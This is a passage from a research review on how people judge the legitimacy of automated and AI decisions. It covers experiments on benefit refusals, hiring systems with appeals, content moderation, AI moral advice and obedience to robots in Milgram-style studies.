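Across all three cases, reasons specific to the individual raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones. Explaining why the person had been refused added 1.22 points to the rating of an automated decision and 0.82 to that of a human one. With such reasons, the gap between human and automated decisions was no longer statistically significant in the asylum and university cases. The estimates imply that an automated letter explaining the refusal would score about 0.6 points higher than an official's letter that explained nothing. The benefit system's curt message may therefore lower its rating more than the fact that a machine wrote it.

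Henning and Langenbach note that German law usually requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions but allows exceptions for automated ones. The law therefore allows authorities to omit reasons where giving them would most improve perceived fairness.

Their results also show that even an uninformative reason can improve ratings. A statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, as every authority is supposed to do, raised ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. The better reasons were also unusually easy to understand. A mother can see why a full daycare centre has no room for her child. A family whose eligibility depends on irregular wages and a disputed rule might find even a truthful explanation unconvincing, and there might be no simple explanation for the decisions of a system that relied on thousands of weak correlations.

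### The same budget, from politicians or an algorithm

These experiments measure fairness in individual cases. A German experiment in April 2019 came closer to measuring legitimacy, using the three dimensions that Scharpf and Schmidt developed for the European Union. The 572 participants, all members of a volunteer panel, read about how the Union divides its annual budget among policy areas. One group read that politicians decide, as they do in reality. Another read that an AI system would decide alone, using all the available data to get the best result. The third read that the AI system would propose a budget and politicians would pass it. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending.

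On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI system below the politicians in every respect. It scored 0.49 points lower on input (whether citizens could take part and have influence) and 0.35 lower on whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. It also scored lower on output, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Participants thought it less likely to achieve goals such as protecting the environment (3.15 against 3.37), and their willingness to accept its budget was 0.35 points lower, although the politicians' budget was identical.

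Participants rated politicians only 1.90 out of 5 for input, and they rated the AI system lower. When politicians passed a budget that the system had proposed, participants thought citizens had less influence than under politicians alone, but rated the two arrangements about the same in other respects. This fits the experiments on human reviewers, although the humans here were elected.

Promising people the best possible result did not convince them that the system was wise. Convincing them would have been difficult, because people disagree about what a good budget is, and nobody can audit a budget the way they could audit eligibility decisions. The participants were also unusually well educated and had volunteered out of interest in such surveys. Even in this experiment, participants were not asked whether an AI system had the right to set a budget, and someone who said they accepted a budget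 may simply have liked how it spent the money.

### Losing to other people

AI can also affect legitimacy without deciding anything. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, the political science term for people accepting an outcome as legitimate even when they do not get their way. They built a voice-based AI that interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work, such as the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should favour local applicants. A language model then predicted how strongly each person would support particular proposals.

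The results appeared as a map of small figures, one for each person interviewed, arranged by predicted support and by how relevant the person's experiences were. Users clicked on three figures with very different views, heard clips of them talking about their lives, and guessed how each would vote. They could also explore the rest of the map. Finally, they learned the majority's decision, with a brief justification.

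In a randomized experiment, 181 participants were assigned to give an interview or not, and to use the map or not. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the map considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted them more and understood other people's perspectives better. They also saw the others as more rational and more deserving of respect. But they were not consistently more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them, and hearing opposing views sometimes made divisions more obvious.

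The authority in this experiment was a majority, and the AI helped the people it outvoted understand why the majority disagreed with them. A family that loses its benefit, by contrast, has not been outvoted. Hearing from taxpayers or families on a waiting list might make it more patient, but their experiences would not show that the system had the family's income right or that a machine was entitled to judge.

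### Readers who had nothing to lose

Almost everyone in these experiments was an observer. Participants in the robot-judge studies rated a procedure that had sent somebody else to prison, and had to guess whether he felt heard. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did ask people whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and the answers were much the same as for the public in general. But these people only had to imagine being affected. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people on how AI systems allocate resources, whether the outcome was favourable predicted perceived fairness and acceptance better than any other single factor, so people who had really lost an income might answer differently.

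Some researchers have tried to make experiments more realistic by having participants go through a procedure themselves instead of reading about someone who did. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a simulated self-service kiosk to study how the stakes and the division of work between humans and AI affect fairness. A study this small may detect only large differences, though, and participants' livelihoods were not at risk in the simulation.

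Many of the cases were also only mildly coercive. A shop that refuses a $2,500 refund or a city that can't offer a daycare place is turning down a request, whereas a court that denies bail locks someone up. The fairness gap did not differ significantly between the refund and the prison sentence, which suggests that it does not depend much on coercion. But no participant had to decide whether to obey, so the experiments can't show whether people who think a machine less fair would also feel less bound by its orders, or would pay a fine from a human judge more readily than the same fine from an algorithm.

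The machines in the stories were also much more limited than those of 2026. In the robot-judge experiments, a hearing meant talking to a computer that wrote everything down. Fulay's AI interviewer asked follow-up questions based on what people said. Such a system could give a family a longer hearing than most caseworkers have time for. If people rate machines lower partly because they doubt that machines can understand someone's situation, a good conversation might improve those ratings. It might also raise expectations, and a family that had spent 45 minutes explaining its situation to a machine could resent a refusal more than one that had only filled in a form. Experimenters could test this by letting participants make their case to a working system for money they had earned.

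## Experiments that set accuracy against procedure

The experiments on judges, police and letter-writing officials varied who decided and by what procedure, but not how often the decider was wrong, so they can't show whether people want a hearing or an appeal only because deciders make mistakes. Wang and colleagues addressed this question with a conjoint experiment on hiring, in which the systems differed both in how many mistakes they made and in what applicants could do about a rejection.

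### Eight choices between hiring systems

The participants were 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three-quarters of whom said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each saw eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and chose the one they would rather face from each pair. The AI either decided alone, screened out some applicants before a human chose among the rest, or made suggestions to a human who decided. Each system wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. It could also include an explanation, a human evaluation from the outset for anyone who asked (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

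Participants picked systems that allowed appeals 57.9 per cent of the time and systems that didn't 42.3 per cent of the time. The difference of 15.6 percentage points is the average marginal component effect of allowing appeals, the term for a feature's weight in a conjoint experiment.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of winning | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (90% interval) |
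|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 | – |
| A human decides, with help from the AI | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |

Participants valued a human decision about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent, even though the human and AI systems had the same range of error rates. People who imagine facing the decision themselves therefore show a gap similar to the human–AI fairness gap. The audit mattered least. It checks results across groups of applicants, but a rejected applicant cannot use it.

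### What an appeal is worth

Suppose an AI decides alone in two systems. The first wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants and offers neither an appeal nor an opt-out. The second wrongly rejects 30 per cent, or 200 more per 1,000 qualified applicants, but offers both. The first gains 0.285 from its greater accuracy, and the second gains the same amount from the appeal (0.156) and the opt-out (0.129). These equal gains do not by themselves show that job seekers would accept the 200 extra mistakes in exchange for the two procedures.

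Wang and colleagues warn against this. Each average combines how many people like a feature with how strongly they like it, so the effects don't show how much of one feature anybody would give up for another, even though they are on a common scale. Suppose that offering an appeal makes four people out of ten 60 points more likely to choose a system, while the other six dislike the delay and become 10 points less likely to choose it. The average effect is 18 points in favour of appeals, although most of the group is against them. Similarly, some job seekers might care only about errors and others only about appeals, in which case nobody would make the trade that the sum suggests.

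The sum also assumes that an appeal to a human is worth just as much to applicants who could have had a human decide from the start. None of the procedures in the experiment took time or effort, whereas a real appeal takes both and may fail.

### Do people want an appeal only to correct mistakes?

If people value appeals because they correct mistakes, they should value them more when mistakes are common. Suppose appeals reverse half of a system's wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals would save five from wrongful rejection when the error rate is 10 per cent and 15 when it is 30 per cent. People's choices need not change in proportion, but they should change noticeably.

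A right of appeal raised a system's chance of winning by 0.150 when the error rate was 10 per cent, and by almost exactly as much when it was 30 per cent. An ordinary significance test could not show that the effect had held steady, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real change. The experimenters therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is negligible. Before looking at the data, they set 0.05 as the largest change they would call negligible, so the whole 90 per cent interval for the change had to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The effects of the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all met this standard, as did the effect of the explanation, which they analysed separately.

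The effect of human involvement did not grow with the AI's error rate, although it should have if people want humans involved to catch errors. The effect was 0.285 at the lowest error rate, 0.289 at the middle one and 0.239 at the highest. The decline was not significant in a different statistical model, so it may not be real. Participants also slightly preferred an AI that made suggestions to one that screened applicants first. A human sees the applications that the AI would reject only when the AI makes suggestions, yet the preference for suggestions was no stronger when the AI rejected more people by mistake.

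People who reason like Raz should care less about an appeal as mistakes become rarer, while people who reason like Estlund should still want one. The job seekers behaved more like the second group, valuing an appeal about as much at different error rates. The experiment does not show why, and Wang and colleagues leave several explanations open. Applicants may see an appeal as a mark of respect, or distrust any system that is accountable to nobody. They may doubt that a company whose AI makes so many mistakes would run a competent appeal, in which case a greater need for appeals and a lower opinion of them could cancel out. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than stated.

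A more selfish motive would also fit the results. If 200 people apply for one job, 199 will not get it, however accurate the system is. Any of them might like a second chance with a human reviewer, including those the system was right to reject. Someone who simply wants the job can therefore value an appeal at every error rate. The experiment counts against the idea that people want procedure only to correct errors, but it does not establish that they want it for its own sake.

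None of the systems came close to being wise, either. Even the lowest error rate meant that one qualified applicant in ten lost out by mistake. The error rate in the benefit case is measured differently, as the share of decisions to stop a payment that are wrong, which is one in a hundred. If two million households qualify for the benefit and 1,000 of them wrongly lose it in a year, the mistake affects one qualified household in 2,000. The value of an appeal might be steady at error rates between 10 and 30 per cent and still fall sharply somewhere below one per cent.

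### Doubting the system and applying anyway

These choices show only preferences, but the experimenters also asked participants whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. That is very close to asking directly about perceived legitimacy. The average answer was 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, just below the midpoint. Willingness to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24.

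The two answers usually went together, but 7.8 per cent of participants, about 150 people, doubted that employers had the right and still intended to apply. An employer who judged the legitimacy of its system by the number of applications would count these people as satisfied. How strongly participants favoured human involvement in their eight choices was also only weakly related to whether they thought AI hiring legitimate, with a correlation of at most 0.14. The experimenters asked about the right to decide only in general, not about each system, so the experiment can't show whether greater accuracy or a chance to appeal would have persuaded the doubters.

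### Winners and losers

Participants give much more weight to results in experiments that tell them how a particular case ended. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys about decisions that companies make with algorithms, each with 384 to 538 participants. The cases concerned which adverts or songs a user gets, whether a platform removes a video, whom a company hires and which insurance claims it pays. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

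A bad outcome for the person concerned lowered the rating by 44 points once the researchers had accounted for the type of decision. An appeal made up for part of this, but only for the losers:

| Average rating | No procedure mentioned | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |

The 22-point rise for bad outcomes probably overstates the effect of an appeal, because the two columns come from separate surveys. Within a single survey, averaged over good and bad outcomes, an appeal scored eight points higher than only a notice that a computer had decided. A right of appeal also makes a bad outcome less final, so participants may have been responding to the chance that the person would still get the job.

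Other procedures did little or even backfired. In a survey that left out the outcomes, assessing the system's impact or hiring a professional to oversee it produced ratings six or seven points lower than notice alone. When the algorithm had relied partly on the person's race, the average rating was −34 without an appeal and −32 with one. People seem to object to the wrong reason itself, even when they can appeal the decision.

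In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) gave participants a result of their own to judge, whereas the people in these surveys judged what happened to somebody else. The researchers told 579 MTurk workers that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers entered their identification numbers and were told that they had passed or failed. The researchers had assigned the results at random, and explained this to the workers afterwards.

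Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Learning that the algorithm made many more mistakes about women, older people and ethnic minorities than about others had less than half that effect (0.41 points). The experimenters also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, how much the company published about it, and whether staff considered its decisions case by case. Together, these details explained less than one per cent of the differences in ratings.

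Beliefs about accuracy may partly explain the result. Workers who expected to pass but failed had some reason to think the algorithm had made a mistake, and two of the six items in the fairness rating were about mistakes and good decisions. But workers who expected to fail also rated the algorithm less fair when they failed, so disappointment seems to matter too.

Agreeing with a decision has a similar effect to winning, even when the person judging it has nothing at stake. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that divided opinion, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then rated the decider on five items, including whether it should be the authority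 that makes such decisions, which again comes close to measuring the right to decide.

Whether users agreed with the decision could change the total by about 7.4 points out of a possible 20. The largest difference between deciders was 1.8 points, between the experts and the algorithm. The agreement figure is somewhat inflated because one of the five items asked whether users were satisfied with the decision, but the other four gave similar results. There was no sign that users reacted better to an unwelcome decision from experts than to one from an algorithm.

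The users' comments show that people can credit a machine with impartiality, one virtue of a good judge, without granting it authority. Of the four deciders, 51 per cent of users named the algorithm as the most impartial, and only 28 per cent named the experts. But the experts came first for trustworthiness, with 41 per cent against 30 per cent for the algorithm. Another 34 per cent thought the algorithm the least trustworthy, often because it lacked a human grasp of context. Some users favoured it only if somebody checked its decisions or people could appeal to a human.

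### When performance comes first

*Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) studied records of decisions rather than single results, using the same slider with a different set of cases. A human decision-making body or a computer program decided which potholes to mend, which schools got funds, where police patrolled, who got parole, or which health services patients received under the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Participants read that between 10 and 50 per cent of the decisions had been wrong. In the health case, this meant that patients had wrongly gone without care, so it is one of the closest cases in this literature to the benefit case.

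Automated decisions got an average rating of 18 when 10 per cent of them were wrong, about zero at 20 per cent and −26 at 50 per cent. But procedure mattered at least as much. Cutting errors from 30 to 10 per cent raised the rating by an estimated 22 points or so. Telling citizens about the program raised it by an estimated 23 points compared with providing neither notice nor oversight, and having a professional oversee the program added another 11. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because participants in the worst condition read explicitly that the organisation gave citizens no notice and provided no oversight, which sounds like an accusation.

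Each additional ten points of error lowered legitimacy by 15 points for human deciders and by 11 for programs. Participants read an error percentage and did not watch a machine fail, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the well-known finding that people abandon an algorithm once they see it err. Waldman and Martin suggest that people have a lingering faith in technology that protects it from blame. The same figures imply that programs also gain less legitimacy than human deciders do from becoming more accurate.

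In several other experiments, people cared most about performance. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between two deciders at a time. The deciders were either judges and algorithms that decide whether to release defendants before trial, or bank managers and algorithms that decide whether to grant loans. They differed in how many released defendants went on to commit crimes, or how many borrowers defaulted, and in how many white and minority people they wrongly jailed or refused loans.

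The crime or default rate influenced people's choices most, and equal treatment of the two racial groups influenced them least. In the court case, participants valued removing a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention about as much as cutting wrongful detention by three points for both groups. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) likewise found that support for algorithms with more equal results fell sharply as those algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

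Even so, Bansak and Paulson's participants preferred human deciders on average when the human and the algorithm performed equally well, though one group preferred algorithms, according to an extended abstract of the study. Participants who disagreed about who should decide still wanted much the same performance from a human or an algorithm.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) also tested explanations directly against accuracy, in seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted to be able to understand an AI system's decisions however accurate it was, especially when the stakes were high, but they put accuracy first. Interpretability became less important to them as accuracy rose, whereas the job seekers valued an explanation about equally at every error rate.

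Whether people put accuracy ahead of explanation may depend on the type of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, in each of which 18 people spent five days comparing more accurate AI systems with more explainable ones. The jurors preferred accuracy in health care, but in other fields they valued an explanation as much or more. One of their reasons was that an explanation helps people learn and do better next time. This practical benefit doesn't depend on correcting the decision, since a rejected job applicant can learn from an explanation even if the rejection was right.

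### Before the decision and after it

These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because "outcome" covers several different things. A system can have an excellent record and still decide against someone, rightly or wrongly. The job seekers compared records and procedures before they knew their own results, whereas the MTurk workers already knew whether they had passed or failed. A person could sensibly insist on a right to appeal when choosing a system, then forget about it after winning or call the process unfair after losing.

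This also explains how an appeal could matter much more after a bad outcome, as in Martin and Waldman's surveys, yet matter no more to job seekers when errors were common than when they were rare. People who lose want an appeal whether the system is usually right or often wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that the older finding that procedure matters most to people with unfavourable outcomes comes from research that varied what a person received, not how often the authority erred.

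The experiments in which performance mattered most mostly left out the procedures that the job seekers valued. Bansak and Paulson's participants could not choose an appeal over a low crime rate, because none of the deciders offered an appeal. The procedures that made no difference to the MTurk workers largely concerned how the company had built the algorithm, and a worker who failed could not make use of them. Across the studies, people respond more reliably to a remedy they can use themselves than to supervision of the whole system. Human oversight raised the legitimacy of public decisions but lowered that of companies' decisions, although the two studies described it in nearly the same words. Neither study explains the difference. People may expect an overseer hired by a company to protect the company.

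What people know about the system may also matter. *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023) reports an experiment in which 148 people, mostly students in Munich, played a game with money. One player could send money to another, the experimenters doubled it, and the recipient chose how much to return. A scoring system rated recipients from A down to E and lowered the standing of those who kept more than a fair share. Other players could look up a recipient's standing before sending money. Some participants learned exactly how the system calculated scores, while others saw only their standing.

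Among those who saw only their standing, people who had a better experience thought the procedure was more just, and so saw the system as more legitimate. Among those who knew the rules, this link was weak and not statistically significant. When people can't see how a system decides, they may judge it by how it has treated them, much as van den Bos's participants judged an unfamiliar authority by whether it let them speak. The groups had only about 50 people each, and the links are correlations, so believing the system was fair might have made the experience more pleasant, rather than the reverse. But if this explanation is right, the legitimacy of a system that gives no reasons depends on favourable results, and an authority that stops people's benefits can't offer those to the people it decides against.

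### Taking the application elsewhere

A job seeker who dislikes one company's system can apply to another company. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which broadly means staying and complaining. Wang and colleagues treat the opt-out as a form of exit and the appeal as a form of voice. The family in the benefit case can neither opt out nor appeal, and no other agency will pay it. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people in that position.

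When people cannot leave, they might value an appeal more, because it is their only way to resist a bad decision. Or losing an income might make them care only about the result. The two sets of slider ratings weakly support the first possibility. In the companies' cases, a bad outcome lowered ratings by about 60 points when the decision was about adverts or songs, but by only 27 when it was about jobs or insurance claims. In the public cases, human oversight raised ratings above those for notice alone by 19 points for parole, 13 for health care and a statistically insignificant two for potholes.

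So the result seems to matter less, and the procedure more, as decisions become more serious. But parole decisions are both more serious than pothole repairs and harder to opt out of, and these experiments cannot show which difference is responsible. The participants were also reading about strangers, whereas a prisoner denied parole by the program might have cared about little except getting out.

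## Belief in AI's superior judgment, and obedience to machines

In the experiments on accuracy, participants read how often a system was wrong and mostly took the figure as given. Outside an experiment, people would accept an AI system for its wisdom only if they had come to think it wise, and wisdom includes more than skill. A machine that runs the benefit system needs skill at working out which households qualify. One that decides whether a parent is neglecting a child also needs moral judgment. According to van den Bos, people who trust an authority also believe that it means them well. People may come to believe that a machine is skilled long before they believe that it has moral judgment or good will.

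### Smarter than its users

In a May 2026 poll of 1,505 US adults, 56 per cent of the 1,163 who used chatbots thought AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49 per cent in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The share of adults who used a chatbot every week also rose, from 52 to 65 per cent, so some of the increase may come from new users rather than from people changing their minds.

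Two-thirds of these users compare a chatbot's answers with other sources, and half have stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly. Still, 73 per cent follow AI recommendations at least sometimes. They can get a second opinion before doing so, but the family in the benefit case has nowhere to get one.

Expectations of future AI differ widely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026 the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

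These questions are all about skill, and neither poll shows whether any particular achievement has changed people's opinion of AI. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after news of an achievement, and ask separately about AI's skill, its moral judgment and its right to decide.

Some people have much more confidence in AI than the Americans who check its answers. In a paper on the sources of AI's authority in India, Shivani Kapania and colleagues (2022) describe users who treated AI as "100% right and safe". *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) helps to explain this confidence. Its respondents said that trust in automation was high and that many people saw government AI projects as a modern fix for long-standing inefficiency. They also thought that AI gained authority because it seemed neutral and free of human involvement. In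 a 2019 survey of several countries, Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting, futuristic and mostly good for society.

If people accept a machine's authority because it is free of human involvement, they may be judging it mainly by the officials it replaces. Respondents to the 2021 study also said that the data, workings and results of AI systems in India are hard to see, so people may rarely find evidence that would lower their confidence. The phrase "right and safe" describes a machine's performance rather than its right to decide.

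### Moral advice without a name on it

People often prefer machines' answers to moral questions over humans' when they don't know who wrote them. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) collected short explanations of why ten acts, ranging from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. For each act, they took the best explanation written by undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course and the first one written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

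A sample of 286 Americans then compared the two explanations of each act. Nobody had told them that a machine wrote half of the explanations, and only seven guessed. The table shows the average number of pairs, out of ten, in which participants favoured GPT-4, minus the average number in which they favoured the student.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
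| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agreed with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

GPT-4 had its largest lead in intelligence and none in compassion, which is the closest of these qualities to good will. Its competitors were beginners, and its answers averaged 405 characters to their 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style.

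The participants' opinion of AI in general was much lower. After learning that a chatbot had written half of the answers, they rated their willingness to ask AI for moral advice at 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the chance that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62. Both averages are below the midpoint, although they had just preferred a computer's moral reasoning to a human's. An authority depends more on its general reputation than on individual answers, because people seldom see how it reached a decision. The family in the benefit case, for example, receives only a curt message, with none of the reasoning that impressed Aharoni's participants.

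*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to the technology site The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings because the column's questions are so difficult. It is hard to judge who has answered such questions better, so the ratings are stronger evidence of perceived moral expertise than of actual expertise.

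Perceived legitimacy depends on perceived expertise, but expertise alone makes a machine at most a theoretical authority. Appiah's readers can ignore his advice, and someone could think he is the wisest person in New York without believing that he had the authority to fine anyone.

Many people also want a moral decision-maker to have a mind. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, users are more willing to follow a machine's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent. But they may be reluctant to leave moral decisions to a system they believe cannot fully think and feel. More impressive results would overcome this reluctance only if people took them as a sign that the system feels as well as thinks.

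### Taking advice from a bad adviser

If people follow machines because they believe the machines are wise, a machine with a good record should have more influence than one with a bad record. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found no sign of this. In their first experiment, 189 people in Britain considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the experimenters told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate.

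Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher rather than an AI did not significantly change its influence, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1).

In the second experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions before it advised them on a dilemma. It gave useful answers to half of them and nonsense to the rest. For example, it told one participant whose teammates were not doing their share of a project to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. After the chatbot advised them on the dilemma, participants changed their answers to it by an average of 18.5 points, and the quality of the chatbot's earlier answers had no detectable effect on how much they changed.

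The third experiment varied the reasons given for the machine's recommendation. Good reasons made it no more persuasive than no reasons at all, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and his co-authors conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to the machine if the answer seems good enough.

A machine can therefore influence people who don't think it wise. If people generally respond to machines this way, a reputation for wisdom might not make them much more willing to follow one. But anyone can form an opinion about selling a laptop to an uncle, and the final advice looked sensible in itself. A machine's track record may matter more when people can't judge its answer, as when it applies complicated rules to a household's irregular wages.

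People may also follow machines that they say they trust less than other sources. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) describes an experiment in which news items carried a fact-checking label from the Singapore government, a news outlet or an AI. Participants said they trusted the government most and the AI least, but they followed the AI's labels most. The average score for following the label was 0.68 for the AI, 0.61 for news outlets and 0.58 for the government. Surveys of trust may therefore underestimate machines' influence, though a person who accepts a label has changed a belief about the news without submitting to anyone.

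### A robot in the experimenter's place

Obedience experiments test authority more directly, because someone gives an order. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to act as teachers and give a learner an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Many volunteers continued to 450 volts, even though they were visibly distressed. Researchers who repeat the procedure today stop at 150 volts to protect participants.

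For *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński used this shorter version in Poland with 40 people who did not know about Milgram's work. A professor gave the orders to 20 of them and a humanoid robot to the other 20. In each group, 18 people (90 per cent) pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

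The experiment was too small to show that people obey robots as readily as humans, even though the results were equal. When 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference. The shortened procedure is also a poor way to find out whose orders people obey more readily if almost everyone obeys up to 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, again found that 90 per cent of participants in the standard role went to 150 volts, this time with a human in charge. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports that women who give the orders get as much obedience as men.

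Obedience to humans and robots can differ more when the work is boring. At the University of Manitoba, researchers asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000, and urged them on when they wanted to stop. With a human in charge, 86 per cent kept going for the full 80 minutes, while 46 per cent did when a small humanoid robot was in charge. A later study, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap, with 63 per cent obeying a robot and 75 per cent a human.

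People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Even those who didn't walk out may have felt less obliged to make an effort for a machine than for a person. Or the robot may have been a worse supervisor, for example because people thought it wouldn't notice if they slacked. If people did feel less obliged, their slow work would be a sign of low legitimacy that the obedience rate doesn't capture. An agency that counted only how many families repaid their money would miss the same kind of sign.

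### Whose order is it?

Psychologists wrote the script that the robot followed in the Polish experiment, and a university ran the study. Participants may therefore have been obeying the university rather than the robot.

Evidence conflicts on how much the institution matters. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) notes that obedience in Milgram's experiments fell to 48 per cent when he moved them off campus, and to 20 per cent when the person giving orders had no academic affiliation. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of the experiment. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent gave the maximum shock. Eight factors affected whether people went that far, including the experimenter's legitimacy, how directly he gave orders and how far away he was.

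*Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in obedience between a university and other premises, or between a scientific purpose and a marketing one. The procedure stopped at 150 volts, whereas Milgram's figures are for people who went to 450, so prestige might matter only once the orders become more extreme. Like participants in a scientific study, those in a marketing study have agreed to help, and may feel obliged to finish.

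Some psychologists doubt that Milgram's volunteers were submitting to authority. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people do terrible things less because they obey blindly than because they identify with leaders who present those things as virtuous. On this "engaged follower" reading, Milgram's volunteers kept going because they believed in science and wanted to help it.

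Birney and her co-authors tested the engaged-follower reading of Milgram's experiments with an online imitation of his procedure. In two studies, people followed harmful instructions for longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience, which most people see as more scientific, than when they thought they were helping social science. A third study did not find this effect. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged Milgram's experiment with digital technology, found that people's obedience depended on which of the competing influences they identified with more. Critics answer that the engaged-follower reading does not fit the distress of Milgram's volunteers, many of whom plainly wanted to stop.

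If the engaged-follower reading is right, the robot did not need any authority of its own, because participants who believed in the research would have helped with it no matter who read out the instructions. Similarly, some people in the benefit case might obey the AI system only because they care about honest use of public money.

Milgram noticed that people also obeyed because they dreaded seeming rude if they broke off in front of the experimenter. A robot's feelings should be easier to disregard, yet just as many people obeyed it. They may have been thinking of the human researchers who would hear about their refusal, or they may treat a humanoid robot with ordinary politeness. Neither motive involves a belief that the robot has a right to give orders, and politeness would give people little reason to obey a benefit system that communicates by text message.

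### Obeying without believing

Inferring legitimacy from obedience in these experiments would be circular, because psychologists often build legitimacy into the definition of obedience. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, for example, defines obedience as a willingness to meet the demands of a legitimate authority, even against one's own values. On that definition, researchers would have to show that participants thought the robot legitimate before calling their behaviour obedience, because pressing ten buttons shows only that they complied.

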